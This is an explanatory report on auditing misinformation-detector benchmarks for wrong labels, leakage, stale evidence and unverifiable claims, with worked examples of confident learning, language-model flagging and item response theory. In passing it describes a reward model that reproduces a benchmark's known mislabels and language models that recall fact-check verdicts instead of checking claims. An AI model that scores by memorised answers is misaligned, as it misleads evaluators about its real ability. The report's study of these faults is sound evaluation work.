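# Auditing benchmarks for misinformation detectors: label errors, leakage and outdated evidence

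## What a misinformation benchmark measures and what can go wrong with it

A misinformation detector is a program that takes a claim, a social media post or a news article and returns a verdict on it, usually true or false. The simplest detectors count words, and the most elaborate are language models that search the web before they answer. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of items for which someone has already recorded a verdict, called the label. A detector's score depends on how often its verdicts match the labels. Whether the score also measures skill at telling true from false depends on how good the labels are.

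Published scores tend to be high. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed research on automated detection in a corpus that now holds 248 papers from 2009 to 2024. They drew the papers from 23 much-cited surveys and their references, the most-cited results of a set of Google Scholar searches, and a separate search of four computer security conferences. They noted what each paper's detector was meant to detect and how it was tested, and for 87 papers they also coded the datasets, models and input features in depth. Among the papers that report performance, about 70% claim more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. That figure reflects each paper's best result, and it mostly describes trained classifiers, since the review treats language models only briefly. Xiao and Mayer concluded that fully automated detection has limited efficacy against misinformation written by people. One of their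 reasons was that researchers often test a detector on data that is not independent of its training data.

### The parts of an item

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and had paid annotators turn each one into a benchmark item. A later competition on the same data produced a description, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, which prints this item:

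| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. |
| Date | 2 November 2020 |
| Speaker | Morgan Griffith |
| Evidence 1 | Gross US emissions in 2007: 7,371 million metric tons |
| Evidence 2 | Gross US emissions in 2017: 6,472.3 million metric tons |
| Evidence 3 | An estimated rise of 3.4% in 2018, after three years of decline |
| Label | Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking |

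The other labels in AVeriTeC are Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Evidence. Each piece of evidence in the full item is a question with its answer.

Almost every row of this table involves somebody's judgement. PolitiFact quotes Griffith, a congressman from Virginia, as writing "our country" in a newsletter to constituents, and the benchmark has "the USA" so that the claim makes sense on its own. PolitiFact's *Latest Fact-checks on Morgan Griffith* dates the statement to 11 February 2019, more than twenty months before the date in the item. Unless Griffith repeated himself in 2020, the item has the wrong date, which matters because AVeriTeC uses the claim date as the cut-off for evidence. The label is also debatable. Emissions fell by about 12% between 2007 and 2017 and then partly recovered, so a reader who takes "in previous years" literally could defend Supported.

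Many benchmarks record less than this. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,992 claims built from Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write and rate. One item is the sentence "55 million people are living in the United States on U.S. visas", with a language, a topic, a timestamp (22 August 2025), the label False and the links that the note cited. The label is correct. *Fact Check* (Malashenko, 2025) explains that 55 million is the number of people worldwide who hold a US visa, and that some posters misread headlines about it.

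### Detectors and what they read

A trained classifier learns from the benchmark itself. Its builder turns each text into numbers (word counts, a sentiment score, the internal representation of a neural network), sometimes adds data about who posted it and how it spread, and then adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs fit the labels of the training items. *Fake news detection* (D'Ulizia et al., 2021), a survey of 27 datasets, describes this as the usual way to frame the task. Such a classifier has no access to emissions statistics. It can only learn which words, accounts or styles go with which labels. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (2026) points out that it can therefore match the labels in one dataset very well and still do badly on another.

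Verifiers read evidence that comes with the benchmark. In the baseline that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos published, a model marks each question-and-answer pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, and a fixed rule then combines the marks. The verdict is Supported if all the relevant pairs support the claim, Refuted if they all refute it, Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking if they are mixed, and Not Enough Evidence if no pair is relevant. On the Griffith item, a pair that shows the fall and a pair that shows the rebound would produce the recorded label. In the later competition, the organisers supplied a much larger "knowledge store", with an average of 955 documents per claim, and verifiers had to find the useful passages themselves.

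Language models can also answer directly, either from the claim and what they learned in pre-training alone or with the help of web search. Scores can differ greatly depending on what a model is allowed to read, so a score describes the detector and its sources together. On CommunityFact, Grok-4.3 scored 53.85 (on macro F1, explained below, with 100 as the maximum) when it answered immediately, 71.58 when it reasoned first, and 83.80 with web search. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six-point scale, and saw only moderate gains from search. When they gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, including the verdicts, GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the ordinary models unaided.

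The categories overlap in practice, since a verifier can use a language model to read evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims with no evidence, and lists InFact, a system that runs GPT-4o over the knowledge store, at 72.4%.

### Training sets, test sets and two ways to score

Benchmark builders divide their items into training, development and test sets. Developers train a detector on the training set, tune it on the smaller development set, and keep the test set for the final score, which is supposed to show how well the detector does on new items. AVeriTeC splits its claims by date, with 3,068 training claims up to 25 August 2020, 500 development claims up to 31 October 2020, and 1,000 test claims up to 22 December 2021. Singh and colleagues also hold out their most recent claims, and they keep all claims from the same post in the same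 set. A language model that is given only the claim and a question doesn't use the training set, but its pre-training text may well contain fact-checks of the test claims.

Accuracy, the share of test items on which the verdict matches the label, is easy to understand but can easily mislead. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false, and 61% of AVeriTeC's development claims are labelled Refuted. A program that answered "Refuted" to every claim would therefore score 61.0%, compared with GPT-4o's 53.2%.

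Macro F1 guards against this. For one class, say Supported, precision (P) is the share of the detector's "Supported" verdicts that match the label, and recall (R) is the share of claims labelled Supported to which the detector gave that verdict. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving a rare class as much weight as a common one.

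In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B on 2,554 AVeriTeC claims labelled Refuted or Supported, without giving it any evidence. The counts below are calculated from the recall they report for each class.

| | Right on 1,735 Refuted claims | Right on 819 Supported claims | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,468 | 345 | 0.710 | 0.640 |
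| Always "Refuted" | 1,735 | 0 | 0.679 | 0.405 |

Qwen3-14B correctly identified 345 of the 819 Supported claims, a recall of 0.421. It also labelled 267 Refuted claims as Supported, so its precision for Supported is 345 out of 612, or 0.564, and its F1 is 0.482. Its F1 for Refuted is 0.798, which gives a macro F1 (the average over the two classes) of 0.640. Always answering "Refuted" gets an F1 of 0.809 for Refuted and zero for Supported. Qwen3-14B scores three points higher than this constant answer in accuracy and more than twenty-three points higher in macro F1.

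Macro F1 repairs the imbalance between classes and nothing else. It takes the labels as given, just as accuracy does.

### When "A is better" follows from the scores

Suppose a test set has 1,000 claims, each labelled true or false. Detector A matches the label on 850 of them and detector B on 820. A's accuracy is therefore 85% and B's is 82%, a difference of 30 claims.

What these numbers establish is that A agreed with the labels more often. To get from there to "A is better at detecting misinformation", one has to assume a good deal about the data. The labels must be right, or at least wrong in a way that doesn't favour either detector. Someone with the permitted information must be able to settle each claim. Neither detector may have had a better look at the answers beforehand, in its training data or in its evidence, and the verdicts must still hold on the day of the test. (The gap must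 also be larger than chance would produce, and the claims must resemble those the detector will meet in use.)

Singh and colleagues had 361 of their items audited, and the labels agreed with an independent judgement of the facts in 90.3% of cases. At that rate, 97 labels in the test set of 1,000 would be in dispute, more than three times A's lead of 30 claims. A could still be the better detector, since disputed labels might lower both scores about equally, but there is little reason to expect that if A and B are different kinds of detector.

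Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 misinformation datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025. They proposed the name Evaluation Quality Assurance for checking such assumptions. They wanted researchers to argue in every paper's methods section that the data could support the conclusion, instead of trusting a dataset because others had used it. Such a check has to look for five faults, each of which shifts scores in a particular direction.

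Wrong labels cause correct verdicts to be scored as errors, which penalises whichever detector gets closest to the facts, often a language model with search. Meanwhile, a classifier trained on labels from the same source can learn a systematic mistake and be scored as correct for repeating it. Thibault and colleagues had two annotators read the reasoning behind 100 verdicts by GPT-4 with search that were scored as wrong on LIAR-New, a set of PolitiFact statements. The annotators agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 cases. Not all of those labels were plain mistakes. For example, one statement was false only because of a fake video that the item's text doesn't mention.

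Unverifiable items are too vague or incomplete for anyone to judge true or false, such as a remark by "the senator" with no senator named. A true-or-false benchmark has no label for declining to answer, so these items lower the score of a verifier or language model that declines and favour a classifier that guesses from the wording. Thibault and colleagues found many such items in most of the claim datasets they examined.

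Leakage through training exposes a detector to the test answers, or strong hints of them. A trained classifier scores higher when test items share their text, event, source or period with training items. In several of the surveyed datasets, a few keywords or the posting date alone predicted the label. A language model scores higher when its pre-training text included the outcome of the claim, because it can recall the verdict without checking anything.

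Evidence leaks when it states the verdict or derives from it. Leaked evidence raises the scores of verifiers and of language models with search, but doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the claim. The organisers of the AVeriTeC competition found that their knowledge store contained published fact-checks of some of the test claims, and they released a cleaned version. If A reads evidence and B does not, A's lead disappears once 30 of its correct verdicts turn out to depend on such pages.

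Stale items have labels or evidence that were sound when recorded but no longer are. They penalise a language model that searches today's web and favour a detector whose knowledge stops near the date of the label. Lu and Setiawan recall that Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory until 27 May 2021, when it began to allow them again because the hypothesis had started to attract serious attention. If a benchmark had kept the earlier verdict, a detector that read the later coverage and stopped calling the claim false would lose a point.

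## Wrong labels: where they come from and how they are found

A label is wrong when careful reviewers with the same information would give the item a different verdict. The number of wrong labels in a benchmark (its label noise) depends a lot on where the builders got the labels. Most builders rely on the judgement of fact-checking organisations, website raters, crowd workers or a platform's users instead of checking every item themselves. That judgement can be wrong, and builders can also introduce errors when they apply it to an item.

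### Verdicts from professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers' verdicts are usually the best labels available, but even these can differ between organisations. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared the American organisations Snopes and PolitiFact. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used text similarity to find 749 Snopes claims with a counterpart at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 pairs (69.6%). When the researchers reduced both scales to "real" (True and Mostly True) and "fake" (False and Mostly False), 193 pairs (25.8%) still had different labels. They read all 228 pairs whose original ratings differed to find out why.

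| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Miscaptioned, Scam, Satire |
| Different focus | 59 | A 21% pay raise for Congress: False at Snopes, but Mostly False at PolitiFact because office budgets had risen |
| Similar but different claims | 57 | "Five people died" and "only one person died" in the Capitol riot |
| Different dates | 13 | The rapper DMX's vaccination before his heart attack: Unproven at Snopes, False at PolitiFact three days later |
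| Contradiction | 1 | Whether Ben Carson wanted to strip "illegal immigrants" who vote of citizenship |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely, which seems right as an assessment of the fact-checkers. It is less reassuring for anyone building a benchmark, because downloaded ratings don't include the explanations. Someone who merged the two sites into a real-or-fake dataset would get conflicting labels for up to a quarter of the shared claims. Even if all 57 pairs of different claims were among the 193, 136 conflicts would remain.

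Smaller comparisons also find that fact-checkers often disagree. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed on 49 of 77 shared statements, and another in which Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks from the 2022 presidential election. Agreement can be lower still when professionals rate whole articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three fact-checkers all gave the same rating to only 49.3% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42.0%. Their Fleiss kappa was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

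Even deciding whether two fact-checks agree takes judgement. For *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, two researchers looked up 100 PolitiFact statements on other sites and recorded whether each site had checked the statement and, if so, whether it agreed with PolitiFact. The two researchers' initial records matched each other for 94% of the statements for Snopes and 82% for FactCheck.org.

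Benchmarks that draw on many organisations also have to merge different rating scales, which adds errors. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations and reduced the verdicts to six ratings: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. They mapped 68 short verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. They rated the remaining 45,803 with a classifier trained on the hand-mapped ones, which got 84.9% of held-out cases right. At that rate, about 6,900 of the 45,803 ratings would be wrong. They reviewed only the 1,564 predictions with the lowest confidence, so they can have corrected only some of these errors. The true number may well be higher, because they tested the classifier on fact-checks with short, clear verdicts but used it on those without them.

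### One label for many items

Benchmark builders can label dozens of posts from a single fact-check by copying its verdict to everything on the same subject. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes how this was done for Twitter15 and Twitter16, two popular collections of rumours. The builders took an event from a fact-checking site, extracted keywords from the claim, searched Twitter for them, and gave every post they selected the verdict on the event.

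After a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Snopes rated a claim about the crash false because of a fabricated image. The search, which used terms such as "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo", also picked up a tweet that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph, and Twitter15 labels that tweet False. One example doesn't establish an error rate, but posts that correct a rumour would probably receive the rumour's label too, because they tend to contain the same keywords. PHEME, another rumour collection, avoids the problem because its annotators judged each post separately.

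Labels copied from publishers apply to even more material. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2025) explain that experts can label claims, articles or publishers. Labelling at the higher levels takes much less work, since there are far fewer publishers than claims, but it assumes that everything in an article or from a publisher is equally reliable, which is often false. An article can contain many true statements and one lie, and an unreliable site may run accurate stories to look more trustworthy. Verhoeven and colleagues accept this noise in their own dataset to make it larger and more varied, because they want to test how detectors cope with new publishers and events.

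Some benchmarks combine article-level and publisher-level labels. Their builders verify the articles in one class by hand and fill the other class with articles from publishers that have a matching reputation. Label noise is then concentrated in the second class, which makes it harder to account for than noise spread evenly over both.

Other researchers have paid fact-checkers to rate articles instead of relying on publisher labels. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* describes a study that required verdicts on articles within a day of publication, before any fact-checking organisation would have covered them. Because not every article from a suspect site is false, the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers to rate each article, at 10 dollars apiece, and used the most common answer.

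A social media post labelled by the news site it refers to can be mislabelled even if the site's label is right, because the user may have linked to an article in order to refute it. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, labelled about 14,600 tweets on COVID-19 vaccines this way, using lists of 1,380 unreliable and 124 reliable sites. They compared the labels with human judgements on a few hundred tweets, and the two matched fairly well overall. To find the exceptions, they trained a detector on the site-based labels, looked for tweets on which its predictions were uncertain, and had either the detector or a person relabel them.

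### Crowd workers and Community Notes

Crowd work is cheap, but labels from workers who haven't been selected or trained can be close to worthless. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether short texts were consistent with a source passage. Three workers judged each of 400 examples. They agreed unanimously on only 40.8% of them, and their Fleiss kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. The majority vote was "consistent" in 75.8% of cases, a far higher share than in the original labels. The workers had minimal qualifications, though the researchers had already discarded clearly invalid answers. Workers who labelled more examples did better, and datasets whose builders train and test their workers should have cleaner labels.

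*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compares Community Notes with "snoping", the practice of replying to a post with a link to a professional fact-check. On posts with several notes, an average of 83.1% of the notes agreed with the majority verdict on whether the post was misleading. On posts with several fact-check links, the average was 97.9%. The majority verdicts from notes and fact-checks matched on 80.2% of the posts that had both.

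CommunityFact uses only notes that raters with differing viewpoints found helpful, which should remove some of this disagreement. Its labels also depend on a language model, because Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract standalone claims from each post and its note. A claim is labeled False if it comes from the post and the note refutes it, and True if the note supports it. A second pass checks each claim for completeness and for support in the note.

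Such a label may be wrong because the model misread the note or because the note itself is wrong. Singh and colleagues tested for both. Crowd workers recruited through the platform Prolific found the label consistent with the note in 90.9% of cases. The 90.3% in the previous section comes from a stricter test, in which judges assessed the facts themselves. Singh and colleagues used in-house judges rather than crowd workers for this test because they considered the task close to professional fact-checking.

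They found three recurring causes among the 9.7% of items where the judges disagreed with the label. Sometimes the extraction had changed the claim, for example from "the highest" to "among the highest", so the note no longer quite refuted it. Other claims depended on contested legal or historical descriptions, such as the status of Kashmir or of Manchukuo, the state that Japan set up in occupied Manchuria. In the remaining cases, the note addressed the claim's background and supported the label only indirectly. Only the first cause is plainly a labelling mistake. On Kashmir, careful reviewers could defend either verdict, so 9.7% overstates the share of labels that are simply wrong.

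### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is slow, so most audits begin by picking out suspicious labels. Confident learning does this with a classifier trained on the benchmark itself. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied it to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, 600 labelled False and 400 labelled True. The auditor trains a classifier on four fifths of the claims and uses it to estimate the probability of each label for the remaining fifth, then repeats this with a different fifth held out each time until every claim has an estimate. The estimates are "out-of-sample", meaning each comes from a classifier that was not trained on that claim's label. A classifier trained on a wrong label might have memorised it.

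The next step estimates how recorded labels relate to true ones. Among claims labelled False, the classifier's average probability for "false" is, say, 0.80, and among claims labelled True, its average for "true" is 0.70. A claim counts as probably false if its probability for "false" is at least 0.80, and as probably true if its probability for "true" is at least 0.70. The estimate leaves out claims that reach neither threshold. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that generally assigns higher probabilities to one class than to the other.

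| | Probably false | Probably true | Counted | All claims with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled False | 456 | 24 | 480 | 600 |
| Labelled True | 30 | 270 | 300 | 400 |

The auditor scales each row up to its full size. An estimated 30 of the 600 claims labelled False are true, and 40 of the 400 labelled True are false. That makes an estimated 70 wrong labels, or 7% of the 1,000.

The auditor calculates a margin for each claim by subtracting the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the recorded label. A claim labelled False with probabilities of 0.08 for false and 0.92 for true has a margin of −0.84. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, the margin is −0.10. Human reviewers then check the 70 claims with the lowest margins.

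Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five crowd workers and counted it as an error if fewer than three of them chose the recorded label. On average across the ten datasets, 51% of the flagged items were errors by this test. The range was wide, as five of the datasets show:

| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 (20%) |
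| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 (73%) |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

Many of these "errors" would count as ambiguous items in this report's terms. For 552 of the 725 film reviews, no label got a majority among the five workers, and only 173 had a majority for the label that the algorithm proposed. Northcutt and colleagues also found a few cases where all five workers agreed on a wrong correction.

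The method has a more basic weakness on misinformation benchmarks. It assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true class, but when labels are copied from events, the errors cluster in particular events. In Twitter15, a classifier trained on other posts about MH17 would learn to associate "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" with False. It would then assign False to the authentic photograph with high probability, so the wrong label would look correct. The auditor could keep all posts about an event in the same fifth of the data, but the classifier would then have to judge posts about events missing from its training data. In general, a text classifier finds wrong labels that are unusual for the post's wording.

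### Flagging by an ensemble of language models

Language models can compare a claim with evidence without being trained on the benchmark. Nahum and colleagues used four of them (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) with four differently worded prompts each. The prompts asked for a 1 if the claim was consistent with the source passage and a 0 if it was not. The researchers averaged the probability of each answer over all models and prompts. The answer with the higher average was the ensemble's verdict, and that average was its confidence. An item is suspicious if the verdict contradicts the label, and more so if the confidence is high.

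The researchers tested the ensemble on 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two of them, acting as experts, then judged every example where the ensemble and the label disagreed. They saw neither the label nor the ensemble's answer, and they discussed the cases where their judgments differed. The item counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Task | Ensemble disagrees with label | Experts find the label wrong | Error rate |
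|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 | 34 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 28 | 13 | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 6.2% |

Of these datasets, VitaminC is closest to misinformation detection, since its items pair a claim with a passage from Wikipedia. Some errors in the other datasets probably came from carelessness. For example, one passage in BEGIN describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the dataset labels the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent with it. The ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98.

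Across all four datasets, the experts sided against the label in 84 of the 182 cases (46%) where the ensemble disagreed with it. That share rose to over two thirds when the ensemble's confidence was above 95%. Larger ensembles detected errors better and more consistently than smaller ones.

The LIAR-New audit described earlier upheld the model's reasoning in 55 of 100 cases, so a yield of about half seems common. When a capable model contradicts a label, the two are therefore about equally likely to be right, unless the model is very confident. Such disagreements are good enough for deciding which items people should read, but they are a poor basis for changing labels automatically.

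### The ClearFacts pipeline

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, added a stage between the models and the human reviewers. They began with 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification datasets. Each item consists of a document and a statement, and the label records whether the document supports the statement ("attributable") or not. The audit had four steps:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict on every item, with reasons. Seo and colleagues kept the 40% of items on which at least one verdict differed from the label.
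2. Three "judges" assessed the reasons behind those verdicts. Each was the smaller model GPT-4o mini with its own instructions. One judge looked at whether the reasoning covered every part of the statement, another at whether it led to the verdict, and the last at whether each step was sound. An item went forward only if all three approved, which left 344.
3. Two annotators, from a group of five of the researchers, read each of the 344 items with the model's reasoning. They answered two questions: is the reasoning correct, and is anything about it debatable?
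4. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the item counted as mislabelled. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, the model had made a mistake. All other items counted as ambiguous.

The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of items. They rechecked 171 items where a slip might explain the disagreement, and revised some of their answers. The final count was 117 mislabelled items, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors. Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items, removed the ambiguous ones, and called the result ClearFacts.

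This method saves a lot of labour. Each item took about four minutes, so if that is the time for one annotator, two annotators needed roughly 46 hours in total for the 344 items, compared with the 233 hours that all 1,749 would have taken. The yield was also high, since only a fifth of the inspected items were model errors.

The audit found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the collection) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). Before the audit, Seo and colleagues had used a language model to discard statements that looked unverifiable, and had then balanced the two labels. The rates in the original datasets may therefore differ, and Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets.

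Most of the corrections also changed "not attributable" to "attributable". The number of items labelled "not attributable" fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled "attributable" rose from 872 to 897, even though ambiguous items were removed from both groups. The original annotators may have been too strict, or the four models may have been too lenient. If the models were too lenient, they would rarely have contradicted a label that was wrongly "attributable", and those errors would still be in ClearFacts.

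### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions. It can also expose a faulty answer key. If the best pupils are marked wrong on a question more often than the weakest, the key is probably wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 language models instead of pupils, using seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total, and recorded which answers matched the labels.

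Their model of an item gives the probability that a language model of ability θ matches the label:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of matching the label is c for a model of very low ability and d for a model of very high ability. If the label is correct, d should be close to 1, since a perfect model would always match it.

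Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities, using only items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared how well each version explained the results. For example, if a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, a weak model (θ = −1) matches the label 56% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1) 94% of the time. With d = 0, the weak model matches 44% of the time and the strong one 6%. If the version with d = 0 fits the models' answers better, the item is suspicious, and its place in the queue depends on the difference in fit.

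GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled, based on the judgements of several strong models. It classified 81% of the 874 items that fitted d = 0 better as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. These figures need some caution because they show how well one model-based method agrees with another. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models contradicted the label, came close, with 91.5% of its top 200 classified as mislabelled.

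Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found many errors in newer benchmarks that came from older ones. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants. Misinformation datasets can have the same problem because their builders often merge existing collections.

Known errors are also useful because a model that reproduces a benchmark's mistakes has probably learned from that benchmark or been tuned to it. One of the tested models, a reward model (which scores other models' answers), matched 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for similar models.

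None of the seven benchmarks concerns misinformation, but the method requires only the item-by-item results of many detectors. It also assumes that "ability" means skill at finding the truth. On a dataset like Twitter15, the highest-scoring classifiers may be those that have best learned which keywords go with which label. They would predict the wrong label for the MH17 photograph, so the item would appear to be correctly labelled.

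### What the methods miss and which detectors they favour

All these methods save work by leaving most items unread, so the error counts they produce are minimums. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items in the ClearFacts audit. If 2% of them have wrong labels, that adds about 28 errors to the 117 already found and raises the error rate from 6.7% to 8.3%. Seo and colleagues believed from preliminary experiments that few such errors remained, but even a low error rate produces many errors in a large dataset. In Land and Bikel's data, an error rate of 3% among the roughly 18,300 unflagged items comes to about 550 faulty items, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. To estimate the true rate, an auditor needs people to check a random sample of the unflagged items.

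Label errors are especially likely to go undetected when the models share them. As Nahum and colleagues point out, a language model that memorised a dataset during training would tend to repeat the dataset's mistakes instead of flagging them. With misinformation, this can happen even if the model never saw the dataset, because fact-checks are widely published. If a fact-checker gets a verdict wrong, the same wrong verdict may appear in both the benchmark and the model's pre-training data.

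Partial correction can also distort a comparison between detectors. Suppose 60 labels in a benchmark are wrong. Detectors A and B each give the correct verdict on 40 of these items and repeat the wrong label on 20, and they do equally well on everything else. Their correct verdicts overlap on 25 items. An auditor who uses A to find errors will check and correct the 40 labels that A contradicts. A then gets credit for all 60 items, because it matches the 40 corrected labels and the 20 that are still wrong. B gets credit for only 30, because it matches 25 of the corrected labels and 5 of the wrong ones.

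| Score on the 60 items | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| With the original labels | 20 | 20 |
| After correcting the labels that A contradicts | 60 | 30 |
| After correcting the labels that A or B contradicts | 45 | 45 |
| With all 60 labels corrected | 40 | 40 |

Using only detector A to choose which labels to recheck gives it a 30-item lead over an equally good detector. Using both detectors restores the tie but still overstates their accuracy, because nobody rechecks the 5 items on which both give the same wrong answer as the label.

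Nahum and colleagues' results are open to this bias because they changed labels only where their ensemble had disagreed with the original ones, and then scored its members on the new labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on data from the same datasets, fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Much of the improvement is probably real, given that the experts judged the items blind. GPT-4o, which wasn't in the ensemble for these datasets, gained almost as much, from 0.74 to 0.83, but it is closely related to GPT-4 and its predictions are likely to conflict with many of the same labels. Label errors that the ensemble missed but a quite different detector would have caught stayed in the data and lowered that detector's score.

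Seo and colleagues left their four flagging models out of the ranking for this reason. That removes the most direct advantage, but some probably remains because the ranking still included a smaller Llama model and o1, which comes from the same developer as o3-mini and GPT-4o. An auditor comparing detectors from different families would do better to flag items with models from several families, or with the detectors being compared, as in the third row of the table.

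What reviewers see before they decide can also affect the corrected labels. In the ClearFacts audit, they first read the model's argument, and they saw only arguments that three judges had already approved. They could accept a fluent argument for the wrong verdict, and the new label would then favour every detector that makes the same mistake. Nahum and colleagues' experts had to reach their own verdict first, which takes longer but prevents the model's answer from influencing the new label.

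## Claims that cannot be verified

Many items in misinformation benchmarks have no correct label for a reviewer to assign, because their text omits something the verdict depends on or allows more than one reading. A detector can still match the existing label by luck or by exploiting a pattern in the data, but such a match is weak evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones.

### Missing references, missing evidence and several readings

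*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) gives "The senator said the earth is flat" as an example of a claim that nobody can check, because it doesn't identify the senator and a web search can't reveal whom the writer meant. Some items contain no claim at all. The test set of LIAR, a widely used collection of PolitiFact statements, includes headings such as "On banning earmarks" and "On redistricting". GPT-4 failed to give a usable rating for 69 of LIAR's test items. One of the researchers read all 69 and found that none could be judged without more information.

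Other claims omit information that a search could supply. Thibault and colleagues give the example of a claim that Spanish law lets people go running during a state of alarm. The claim doesn't name the law, but the country and subject make it easy to find. A detector can check this claim with web search but not from the claim alone.

Ambiguous claims are a separate problem, because careful reviewers can check them and still defend different verdicts. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. This example comes from *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), in which crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into nearly 11,000 claims and compared them with Wikipedia articles. For 15% of the claims, one section of the article supported the claim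 and another refuted it, typically because the answer varied by place or time.

### The feasibility test

Thibault and colleagues measured how common uncheckable claims are in 29 of the datasets they surveyed. Eight expert annotators, three of them authors of the survey, put each claim into one of three categories:

- **Feasible:** the text alone gives an AI system enough to settle the matter, as in "Bill Clinton death ruled a homicide, death by poison".
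- **Feasible with web search:** a key detail is missing, but the system could find it online, as with the Spanish law.
- **Not feasible:** the claim is too vague or incomplete even for a search. One example is the claim that COVID-19 cases are rising because testing is rising, which gives no place or period.

The annotators judged 1,230 claims, about 42 per dataset. GPT-4o mini judged 8,700 more, 300 per dataset, after being told that the system would receive only the claim's text, not its date.

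Each of the nine annotators, human and AI, found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without a search. Even with a search, fewer than 75% of the claims were feasible to assess in 24 of the 29 datasets, and Thibault and colleagues consider that threshold generous. The five datasets that reached it were Climate-Fever, FaVIQ, FEVER, FEVEROUS and HoVer. In all of these but Climate-Fever, people or programs wrote the claims for research, and a claim written for a dataset is likely to name its subject. Collections of real political statements and rumours, including LIAR, PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16, missed the threshold.

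Datasets of longer texts did better, with six of nine reaching 75%. A paragraph usually has room for the names, places and dates that a single sentence leaves out. Part of the difference may come from the method, though, because only GPT-4o mini assessed the paragraphs, and its ratings tended to be more generous than the human annotators'.

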